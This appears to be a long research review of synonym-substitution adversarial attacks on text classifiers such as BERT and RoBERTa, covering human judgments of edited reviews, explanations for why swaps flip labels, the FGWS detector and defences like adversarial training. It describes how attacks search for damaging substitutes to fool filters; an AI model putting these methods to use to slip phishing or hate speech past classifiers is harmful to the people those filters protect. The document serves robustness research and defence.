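| "a passable date film" | "a presentable date film" | Negative, then positive |
| "some clever bits" | "some clever smithereens" | Negative, then positive |
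| "hardly memorable" | "just memorable" | Negative, then positive |
| "a story powerful enough" | "a story pompous enough" | Positive, then negative |
| "beautifully articulated portrayals" | "terribly jointed portrayals" | Positive, then negative |

"Presentable" is a fair substitute for "passable", so BERT made a mistake. "Clever smithereens" is nonsense in this sentence, but it doesn't turn the reviewer's mild disappointment into approval. Readers would probably give the review the same label but object to the changed meaning. The last two edits are worse, because "pompous" and "terribly" replace praise with criticism. BERT's new label is at least partly reasonable in those cases, although the published success rate counts all five as errors.

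### Setting the constraints by human judgment

The stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built is called TFAdjusted. They set its constraints in two steps.

They first showed crowdworkers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity in counter-fitted embeddings at 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees, compared with 60 degrees for TextFooler. Keeping this word threshold fixed, they then generated edited texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning. They also added LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, and rejected any edit in which it found a new error.

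| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

TFAdjusted succeeded in one of the nine random attempts where TextFooler had succeeded. It changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", which is odd but better than TextFooler's "smithereens".

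Most of the fall in the success rate comes from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the success rate on IMDB rose to 87.1%. Removing only the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. TextFooler's high success rate had therefore depended mainly on substitutes that were not very similar to the original words.

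Hauser and colleagues, who tested attacks on BERT in 2021, agree that TextFooler's limits are too loose but object to how Morris and colleagues tightened them. A similarity threshold set at the point where people agree on average also excludes acceptable swaps that score lower, and crowdworkers in Hauser's study accepted some swaps with lower scores. TFAdjusted's success rates may therefore underestimate how many reviews have a meaning-preserving edit that fools BERT.

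Hauser and colleagues found that the success rate also falls sharply under less extreme limits. TextFooler's standard code checks each new version of a text only against the previous one. When they kept its thresholds but compared each version with the original, its success rate fell from 90.5% to 49.2% on short Yelp reviews and from 85.0% to 24.9% on AG News. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 11.1% on Yelp and 7.5% on AG News. They measured sentence similarity with a different encoder from the one used for the 0.98 threshold, so the two sentence limits are not directly comparable.

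### From single swaps to whole edits

Hauser and colleagues were the most critical of the attacks, concluding that between 96% and 99% of successful edits do not preserve the meaning. They had crowdworkers judge single swaps, not whole edited texts, and then calculated how often all the swaps in an edit would be acceptable.

Workers judged 100 swaps from each of four attacks. Each swap appeared in an eleven-word passage with the changed word highlighted, and five workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the passage's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an edit counted as valid only if every swap in it was valid.

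| Attack | Average rating in context | Valid swaps | Estimated valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

Let *q* be the share of valid swaps, and let p(*i*) be the share of successful edits that contain *i* swaps. If the swaps in an edit are independent, all *i* of them are valid with probability *q* multiplied by itself *i* times. The share of valid edits is then

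P(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, *q* is 0.24, so an edit with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two swaps, 1.4% with three (0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24), and less than one in a million with ten. TextFooler changed about ten words in a typical AG News item, so nearly all of the estimated 4% must come from edits with very few swaps. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, 26% of its successful edits on Yelp and 11% on AG News changed only one or two words.

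The swaps in a text are not independent, as Hauser and colleagues acknowledge. Some texts contain words with many good synonyms, while others are full of names and technical terms that have none. Suppose half the texts have a 44% chance of a valid swap and the other half a 4% chance. The average is still 24%, but the chance that three swaps are all valid is (0.44³ + 0.04³) / 2 = 4.3%, about three times the original figure.

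Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is still too generous to the attacks, because readers who see several changes in a sentence are probably less willing to accept it than someone who judges each change separately. That seems plausible, though they did not test it. They also point out that most of the attacks choose the last swap for its similarity, which makes it milder than the others. This seems to count against their argument, because an edit with a single swap contains only that milder swap and may be better than the formula assumes.

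The 4% figure is uncertain because it assumes that the swaps in an edit are independent. Even without that assumption, the chance that every swap in an edit is valid can't exceed the chance that any given one is. If swaps in short and long edits are equally good, at most 24% of TextFooler's edits can be valid, so most would still fail by this standard.

The standard is demanding, since one bad swap among ten makes a text invalid even if it affects a detail unrelated to the verdict. Hauser and colleagues also based their estimate on news items and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, and did not test film reviews. On IMDB, TextFooler changes a smaller share of the words, but the reviews are long, so a typical edit still has around a dozen swaps.

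### Are the replacements synonyms?

If so many swaps change the meaning, the attacks may not be using synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked about 26,600 replacements against WordNet. The replacements came from 4,140 news items that fooled a BERT classifier after PWWS altered them.

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, so a replacement may be a synonym for the wrong sense of the original word. For "recommend", WordNet lists "commend" under the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for something. Only "commend" fits a film review that says "I highly recommend it". In the news items, 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in a different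 tense.

The ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues support this. When crowdworkers saw PWWS's word pairs on their own, they rated them 3.83 out of 7 on average, almost the same as TextFooler's 3.88. In context, PWWS's average fell to 2.70, while TextFooler's fell only to 3.47. Many of PWWS's pairs evidently look acceptable on their own but not in a sentence.

Chiang and Lee then examined where the other attacks get their substitute words. For each word TextFooler had replaced in the news items, they collected 30 candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and 30 from BERT with the word hidden.

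| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 |

These figures probably make the candidates look worse than they are. In the "recommend" example, WordNet offers a single synonym in the right sense, so even a perfect list of 30 candidates could contain only one such synonym. Readers may also accept replacements that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms. Chiang and Lee used software to decide which sense a word had in its sentence, so any mistakes would put some good replacements in the wrong row. Chiang and Lee still require a replacement, at minimum, to be in WordNet's synonym set, because a word outside the set is unlikely to preserve the meaning.

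A poor list of candidates would do no harm if the constraints removed the bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested the three usual filters.

- **Word similarity** separates synonyms from antonyms very well, scoring 0.980 on a measure where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. It scored only 0.627 at separating synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense. It rated other forms of the same word as closer than real synonyms.
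- **Sentence similarity** gave nearly the same values whether the new words were synonyms or antonyms. Even with up to ten words replaced by randomly chosen common words, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks accept anything above about 0.85 or even less.
- **LanguageTool** missed most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. It reported only 0.97 errors per item.

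TFAdjusted has the weaknesses of both the word filter and the grammar checker. Its high threshold for word similarity favours different forms of the same word, and the grammar checker misses many that don't fit. Chiang and Lee found that its edits of news items were largely such changes. Its grammar check therefore lets through some edits that a careful reader would reject, although its thresholds also exclude some acceptable ones. Morris and colleagues themselves note that LanguageTool has trouble with the MR sentences, which are all lower case with spaces around the punctuation.

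### Do readers notice that something is wrong?

Readers can accept the meaning of a text and still suspect that someone has tampered with it. Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers a mix of original MR sentences and versions edited by TextFooler, and asked whether each was real or altered by a computer. The crowdworkers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57.0% of the edited sentences and 18.6% of the originals as altered. With edits by TFAdjusted, which uses stricter constraints, their accuracy fell to 58.8%, so the constraints made the changes harder to spot but didn't hide them completely.

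Dyrmishi and colleagues found similar rates with different participants and more attacks. Their readers suspected 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the originals. Suspicion mostly followed how clear readers found the text, as they suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". In the texts they suspected, they identified 45.3% of the changed words.

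An edited text can read oddly and still express the same opinion. Compared with unedited texts, readers gave TextFooler's edited texts the original label about as often, although they suspected that 61.5% of them had been altered. BAE's edits looked more natural and drew less suspicion, but they misled readers about the opinion far more often.

### Why the studies disagree

For the same attack, one result is 92% agreement on labels and another is an estimated 4% of edits being valid. Most of this gap arises because the readers had to judge different things.

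| Study | What readers saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Originals and edited sentences, shuffled | Label | 92% agreement |
| Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues | One full review | Sentiment | 93% kept |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | One short text | Label | 85.9% correct |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Original and edited text together | Meaning | 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4 |
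| Morris and colleagues | Both texts, with changes highlighted | Meaning | 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | An eleven-word passage, with the change highlighted | Meaning | 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 7 |

The three studies of labels and sentiment agree fairly well, and so do the three studies of meaning when their scales are converted to run from 0 to 100. On that scale, TextFooler scores 49 in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 57 in the one by Morris and colleagues, and 41 in the one by Hauser and colleagues. The conversion is rough because the studies labelled their answer options differently, but all three groups of readers were close to undecided. The 4% figure from Hauser and colleagues is much lower because they turned the ratings into a yes or no for each swap and then required every swap in a text to pass.

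Highlighting probably lowers the ratings as well. Someone who compares two 200-word reviews without highlighting can easily miss the changed words and will tend to say the reviews match. Hauser and colleagues chose short, marked passages for this reason. None of these studies showed the same edits to some readers with highlighting and others without, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The results also depend on how carefully readers answer. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many crowdworkers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence, apparently because both words fit the same gap. The researchers added a warning and test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. Morris and colleagues did not use test questions but recommended them for future surveys. If some of their workers made the same mistake, the average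 of 3.28 is too high.

Synonym attacks probably damage film reviews less than the results for news suggest, because reviews consist largely of ordinary adjectives and verbs. News items name people, places and companies, which rarely have synonyms. In one edit that Chiang and Lee reprint, TextFooler changed "Singapore" to "Malaysia" and "arthritis" to "bursitis".

### If nobody reads the text

Some attackers may not care what a human reader thinks. Morris and colleagues accept that an attack may need fewer or looser constraints in some settings. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that human judgment is essential unless the targeted system neither involves nor affects people. For example, if a program labelled thousands of reviews and published only an average for each film, an edited review that says "clever smithereens" would count towards the average as much as any other.

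Dyrmishi and colleagues answer that most harmful texts need a human audience. Fake news, phishing emails and hate speech have to get past a filter and still have the intended effect on the people who read them. A phishing email in garbled English may pass the filter but convince nobody, and an insult that readers no longer recognize won't offend them. For such texts, a success rate that counts only whether the filter was fooled overstates the threat.

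The synonym attack has a different weakness when the target is a program that averages reviews. An attacker who only wants to raise the average could submit a positive review instead. Disguising a negative review as positive is useful only if the attacker also needs someone to read the criticism.

Even if nobody reads the text, a test of accuracy needs edits that preserve the label, because a classifier is not wrong to change its answer when an edit has reversed the review's opinion. The edits don't have to preserve every shade of meaning. Hauser and colleagues would set a stricter standard, because they regard many of the edited texts as poor data that no classifier should be expected to handle. They think researchers would learn more about a model from a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid edits than from a rate of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

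## Why does a synonym fool a classifier that is right on nine reviews in ten?

Even with much stricter limits on its substitutes, TextFooler can flip some reviews that BERT classifies correctly. Part of the reason is that test accuracy covers only one version of each review, while an attack can choose among millions. But that doesn't explain why a synonym changes the score at all. Researchers have suggested that the substitutes are too rare in the training data, that classifiers rely on words that accompany praise or criticism without expressing it, and that the edited texts are too unlike the training texts.

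### One bad version among millions

Suppose a review has ten words that an attacker may replace, each with four synonyms. Each position then has five options, including the original word, so the review has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. Test accuracy depends on only the original version. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both set a much harder standard, under which the label must stay the same for every combination of synonyms.

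A classifier can be right on almost every version of a review and still be easy to fool. In an invented example, a review has log-odds of 2.0 for the correct label, a probability of 88%, and ten of its words can each be replaced with one of four synonyms. Keeping the original word shifts the log-odds by 0, and the four synonyms shift it by −0.30, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. The shifts add up, but in most of the 9,765,625 possible versions they largely cancel out, and only 7,898 versions get the wrong label. The classifier is therefore right on 99.92% of all versions, and someone who tried 100 at random would have about an 8% chance of finding an error. An attacker who sees the scores can test all 40 synonyms separately, then insert the most damaging one at seven positions. This shifts the log-odds by −2.1 in total, which flips the label.

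Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found a similar gap in real reviews. They attacked RoBERTa on IMDB and on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. RoBERTa's accuracy on the full test sets was 93.4% for IMDB and 94.9% for SST-2.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack, IMDB | Accuracy after attack, SST-2 |
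|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Random words, most damaging synonym | 41.5% | 68.9% |
| PWWS | 41.0% | 57.4% |
| Genetic attack | 47.7% | 40.8% |

The first two attacks differ in how they choose the synonym, so comparing them shows the effect of the search. On IMDB, choosing the most damaging synonym instead of a random one lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by another 46 percentage points. PWWS also chooses which words to replace first. This made almost no further difference on full reviews, but it did matter on single sentences, where there are fewer words to choose from.

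A search can flip the label only if the classifier already scores some synonyms differently from the words they replace. If every synonym left the log-odds unchanged, all 9.8 million versions of the review would get the same label.

### Are the substitutes too rare?

A classifier can learn little about a word's link to sentiment if the word rarely appears in the labelled reviews it trains on. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes appeared in the training data, then averaged the natural logarithms of the counts. For the genetic attack on IMDB, the average fell from 6.5 for replaced words to 3.7 for substitutes, or from about 665 occurrences to 40 for a typical word. For PWWS, it fell from 6.9 to 4.4, or from about 990 occurrences to 80. The substitutes were rarer than the words they replaced even when the researchers left out substitutes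 that never appeared in the training data.

Hauser and colleagues found an even larger difference on Yelp reviews. The median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 4,240 times in the training data, and the median substitute occurred 19 times. BERT-Attack was an exception. Its medians were 4,521 and 3,398, yet it flipped 93% of the labels, so an attack can succeed with common words. Hauser and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack's loose constraints let it find damaging words that the other attacks must reject.

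Rare words don't necessarily fool the classifier either. In the experiment with RoBERTa, the random synonyms were the rarest substitutes, with an average log frequency of 3.4, but they did the least damage. Most words in a review are common and many of their synonyms are not, so almost any synonym attack will lower the average word frequency. The lower frequency may be partly a by-product of using synonyms.

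*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different task. It tested detectors of machine-written text by replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms, many of them less likely in context. The substitutions misled detectors that measure how predictable each word is, but hardly affected classifiers trained on labelled examples.

To test the role of frequency, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer candidates, which would have weakened them anyway. The evidence that rarity causes the errors is therefore still mainly correlational.

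### Using rare words to detect an attack

Rarity can still help to detect attacks, whether or not it causes the errors. The detection method of Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, called FGWS, works in three steps:

1. Find all words in the text whose training frequency is below a threshold.
2. Replace each with the most frequent word among its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, provided that this word is more frequent.
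3. Submit the new text to the classifier. If the score for the label it first predicted falls by more than a second threshold, report an attack.

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa's output went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. The FGWS defense replaced the two rare words with "smart" and "sweet", and the score returned to 99.9% positive.

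On IMDB, FGWS detected 81.5% of the genetic attack's successful edits and 76.4% of those by PWWS, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unedited reviews. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.4% for the genetic attack and 82.3% for PWWS. The paper's headline F1 score of 91.4% is for a simpler attack that replaces randomly chosen words with the most damaging synonym. On the short SST-2 sentences, FGWS detected only 57.0% of the genetic attack's edits and 65.6% of those by PWWS.

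These F1 scores apply when half the texts are attacks. If PWWS had altered 100 out of 10,000 reviews, FGWS would catch about 76 of them and raise about 920 false alarms, so only one alarm in thirteen would be correct.

FGWS also recovers many of the correct labels by replacing the rare words, which raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB after the PWWS attack from 41.0% to 75.4%. This doesn't prove that rarity caused the errors, because FGWS often puts the original word back, as it did with "smart" and "sweet". That would correct the label no matter why the substitute had changed it.

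### Words that accompany an opinion without expressing it

A classifier learns which words predict the label in its training reviews, and some of those words don't describe the film's quality. If many of the reviews of horror films are negative, "horror" becomes evidence for the negative label. Replacing it with a synonym that lacks this association could then change the score even though the opinion is the same.

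Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested whether classifiers rely on such words. After excluding the longest 20% of IMDB reviews, they sampled 2,500 and asked two crowdworkers to revise each one so that its verdict was reversed, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and changed the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one for each original, leaving 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

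The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers on the original and revised test reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model that gives each word a weight.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | LSTM, original | LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
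| 1,707 originals and their revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

After training on 1,707 original reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing on the revised ones, and the LSTM did only slightly better. The workers had changed the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion, so those two classifiers must have relied heavily on the other words. BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points.

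The SVM gave high weights to words such as "romantic" and "lives" for positive reviews and "horror", "script" and "minutes" for negative ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so each appeared about equally often with both labels in the combined training set. The SVM trained on that set no longer relied on them. Training on the same number of original reviews had no comparable benefit, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

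Kaushik and colleagues intervened on the association in the training data, and the classifiers' behaviour changed with it. Some of the improvement may come from the revised reviews' recognisable style, which let BERT tell them from the originals with 77.3% accuracy. But learning that style alone should not help a classifier elsewhere, and BERT's accuracy on Amazon product reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1% when revised reviews replaced half of its roughly 3,400 training reviews.

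Kaushik and colleagues' experiment shows that classifiers use irrelevant words, but it did not test synonym attacks, so it does not show that they succeed for this reason. The explanation fits the earlier finding that fewer than a quarter of the words that people and programs replaced appear in a standard sentiment lexicon.

The substitutes also tend to lack the associations of the words they replace. Hauser and colleagues checked which label each word was most typical of in the Yelp training data. Of the words TextFooler removed, 72.8% were most typical of the correct label, compared with 44.6% of its substitutes. With two labels, 50% would mean no overall leaning, so TextFooler mostly replaced words typical of the correct label with words that, as a group, leaned slightly toward the wrong label. PWWS's substitutes leaned further that way, at 33.8%. These figures are correlations, and for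 a word that occurs about a dozen times, one or two reviews can decide which way it leans.

### What a test set leaves out

High test accuracy can hide such habits because the test reviews come from the same collection as the training reviews. If horror films get bad reviews in the training half, they probably do in the test half too. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) calls such patterns systematic gaps. Where a dataset lacks certain kinds of example, a simple rule can get nearly everything right without matching the distinction that people make. IMDB leaves out lukewarm reviews by design, so a classifier can mishandle them without losing any test accuracy. An attack that weakens a reviewer's criticism may turn a negative review into a lukewarm one.

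They propose taking a test example and making small changes that reverse the correct label. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set. Researchers who know the task make the changes without consulting a classifier, so that the results don't depend on the quirks of one model. For IMDB, three people spent about 70 hours rewriting and checking 588 reviews, including the 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used. In one review, they changed the viewer from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and from "quite sick" to "quite happy".

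BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the rewritten reviews. When researchers who had not written the changes labelled a sample of the pairs, their accuracy was almost the same on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%). The rewritten reviews were therefore not simply harder to understand.

BERT labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. It was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the rewritten versions. These error rates add up to almost exactly the remaining 22%, so it can hardly ever have been wrong on both versions of a pair. The two versions have opposite correct labels, so when BERT got only one wrong, it gave both the same label. This happened in roughly a fifth of the pairs.

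Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as almost the opposite of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit must leave the correct label unchanged. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal faults but can't rule them out, since a model may pass because nobody thought of the change that would have exposed a fault.

### Texts unlike the training data

Hauser and colleagues conclude from their experiments that attacks work by producing texts outside the training distribution, meaning texts of a kind that is rare in the training data. An attack can do this by using rare words or by combining common words in odd ways. A phrase such as "clever smithereens" is unlikely to occur in any real review.

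They tested this by adding altered copies of the texts to BERT's training data. In each copy, they replaced many of the most influential words with random neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, favouring the less similar ones as the attacks do. TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News, while accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than half a percentage point.

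This is also an intervention, but it changes two things at once. The altered copies make unusual wording familiar to the classifier, and because they keep their original labels, they also train it to give the same answer after such swaps. Either change could explain the lower success rates. On AG News, more than half of the attacks still succeeded, so either the copies did not resemble the attacks closely enough or unfamiliar wording is only part of the cause. Hauser and colleagues did not repeat the test on film reviews.

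Unfamiliar wording also can't easily explain every error. "Skip the films" contains no rare words or strange combinations, yet the plural was enough to change BERT's classification.

### Keeping the answer when the meaning is gone

The same kinds of model can also react too little when words are removed. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure called input reduction, which removes the word with the least influence on a model's prediction, recalculates the influence of the remaining words, and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same. One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. It gave the same answer when only the word "did" was left of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

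The questions in that dataset shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People scored 31.7 with the shortened questions, against 80.6 with the full ones. On SNLI, the second sentence of each pair shrank to an average of 1.5 words. Feng and colleagues report similar results for IMDB reviews without giving figures. They chose tasks with two inputs for their main tests because the failure is easier to see when a question is reduced to "did", which can't justify any answer, than when a review is reduced to a word such as "terrible", which can still justify a negative label.

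They attribute the failure to overconfidence, since ordinary training never requires a model to lower its score on a text that supports no label. To test this, they trained the model further, penalizing confident answers on the shortened texts. Afterward, they could shorten questions only to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on full questions did not fall. Training on texts shortened at random to the same length did not bring this improvement. The experiment supports overconfidence as a cause of this failure, but it did not include synonym attacks. If sentiment classifiers are overconfident for the same reason, that would help explain why they can give a confident label to an edited review that reads oddly.

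### Why correcting one failure can worsen the other

The usual way to make a classifier less sensitive to synonyms is to train it to give the same label to all texts within some distance of the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show what goes wrong if that distance doesn't match human judgment. A distance *d* is aligned with human labels if, for every text x,

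d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

whenever people give x₁ the same label as x and give x₂ a different one.

The number of changed words fails this test. Replacing three words of a bad review with synonyms gives a distance of 3, while changing "terrible" to "superb" gives a distance of 1. A classifier trained to ignore all changes up to distance 3 would therefore ignore the change to "superb" as well as the synonyms. If the limit were below 1, it would ignore neither change. Sentence similarity has much the same weakness, since Chiang and Lee found that it hardly distinguishes synonyms from antonyms. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because such a distance would let anyone label a new example by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

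The experiments used images of handwritten digits. One model came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change within a set limit could alter its correct answer. The researchers then altered images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it covered changes that should have altered the model's answer.

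In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same trade-off in text, using MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the same task as SNLI. One attack replaced words with synonyms to change the model's answer. The other replaced a single word with an antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
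|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T, which adds successful attacks to the training data | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER, which swaps in random synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced, with synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonyms but made BERT more likely to overlook an antonym. With RoBERTa, the success rate of the antonym attack rose further, from 55.9% to 67.2%, possibly because Chen and colleagues took SAFER's synonyms from ordinary word vectors, in which antonyms can lie close together. Some of the training swaps may therefore have reversed the meaning while keeping the old label.

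The trade-off is not inevitable, since A2T made synonym attacks less successful without clearly making antonym attacks more successful. Balanced training keeps a text's vector close to those of its synonym versions and far from those of its antonym versions. It protected better than ordinary training against both attacks, but less well than SAFER against synonyms. Chen and colleagues also found the trade-off when they trained models with SAFER to recognise duplicate questions, but they did not test sentiment classifiers.

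## Can training or proof protect a classifier against these edits?

The simplest defence is to attack a classifier, add the edited reviews to its training data under their original labels, and train it again. Results are mixed. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 edited reviews and saw no gain in robustness. Jin and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MR under the TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, though the attack still flipped most of its predictions. Morris and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds and found no significant change.

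Training on larger sets of edited texts has not settled whether this kind of training protects a classifier. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, used PWWS to add edited texts equal to a tenth of the training data. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their whole training sets, producing 179,335 extra texts for Yelp and 103,026 for AG News. The table's accuracies under attack for Yelp and AG News are calculated from the published success rates.

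| Study | Classifier, texts and attack | Under attack: before, after retraining | Unedited texts: before, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | LSTM, IMDB, PWWS | 26.3%, 29.3% | 88.8%, 87.9% |
| Wang and Wang | CNN, IMDB, PWWS | 13.5%, 10.5% | 87.6%, 86.3% |
| Hauser and colleagues | BERT, Yelp, TextFooler | 9.3%, 4.7% | 97.3%, 96.7% |
| Hauser and colleagues | BERT, AG News, TextFooler | 14.2%, 41.3% | 94.6%, 94.3% |

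The changes on film reviews are small enough to be due to chance, given 1,000 test reviews. BERT became much harder to fool on news but slightly easier to fool on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the classifier learns little from the edits. TextFooler had to replace 16% of the words in Yelp reviews, compared with 24% in news items.

A fixed set of edits shows where the old classifier went wrong. Retraining moves the decision boundary, and the next attack searches for errors near the new one, with many possible edits left to try. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed at most eight substitutes per word and still counted a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review.

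### Attacking the classifier while it learns

Adversarial training in the stricter sense generates new edits throughout training. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, give its objective, which in the notation used here is

min over θ of E [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, S(x) for all permitted versions of review x, and L for the loss on version x′ with correct label y. E is the average over the training reviews. The inner step finds the version with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Adversarial training repeats the inner step as the weights change, whereas retraining on a fixed set performs it only once, using the weights from before retraining.

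The repetition makes training much slower. On AG News, training BERT took Hauser and colleagues 19 minutes normally and 160 hours while generating edits. The longer training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 34.5%, and accuracy on unedited news from 94.6% to 92.8%. On Yelp they stopped after 108 hours, before the training had converged, with a success rate of 59.5%. Their faster method, augmentation with random neighbours, took nine hours and resulted in a success rate half as high.

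Gradients make the inner step faster. *S-GBT* compares two gradient-based methods on IMDB. ATFL uses a fast gradient search to produce edited texts and adds them to the training data. ASCC trains on damaging points within the region spanned by the vectors of a word and its synonyms, whether or not those points match real words. With no defence, 0.6% of the reviews that a CNN had classified correctly kept their label under PWWS, compared with 63.6% with ATFL and 74.0% with ASCC. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89.7% to 85.0% with ATFL and 84.8% with ASCC.

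The search in the inner step can still miss the worst version. Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They trained a small convolutional network against HotFlip, with up to three synonym swaps per sentence. No test sentence had more than 5,136 versions, so they could check them all. The network classified 76.8% of the sentences correctly under HotFlip, and 74.6% when it had to label every version correctly.

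HotFlip therefore missed few of the synonym substitutions that flip the label. One that it missed changed "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution", which turned a negative label positive. With typing errors instead of synonyms, a sentence had up to 1.4 million versions, and the two corresponding figures were 74.9% and 25.8%. Surviving one attack is weaker evidence of robustness when the attacker has more options, and a full-length review has far more synonym versions than a single sentence has versions of either kind.

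### One code for each group of synonyms

Swapping one word for another can't change a classifier's output if the classifier receives both words in the same form. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, use an encoder to replace each word with a code shared by its synonyms before the text reaches the classifier.

1. Go through the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word, skipping words that already have a code.
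2. Find the word's ten nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in counter-fitted embeddings. If any of them has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
3. Pass this code on to all neighbours that have none.

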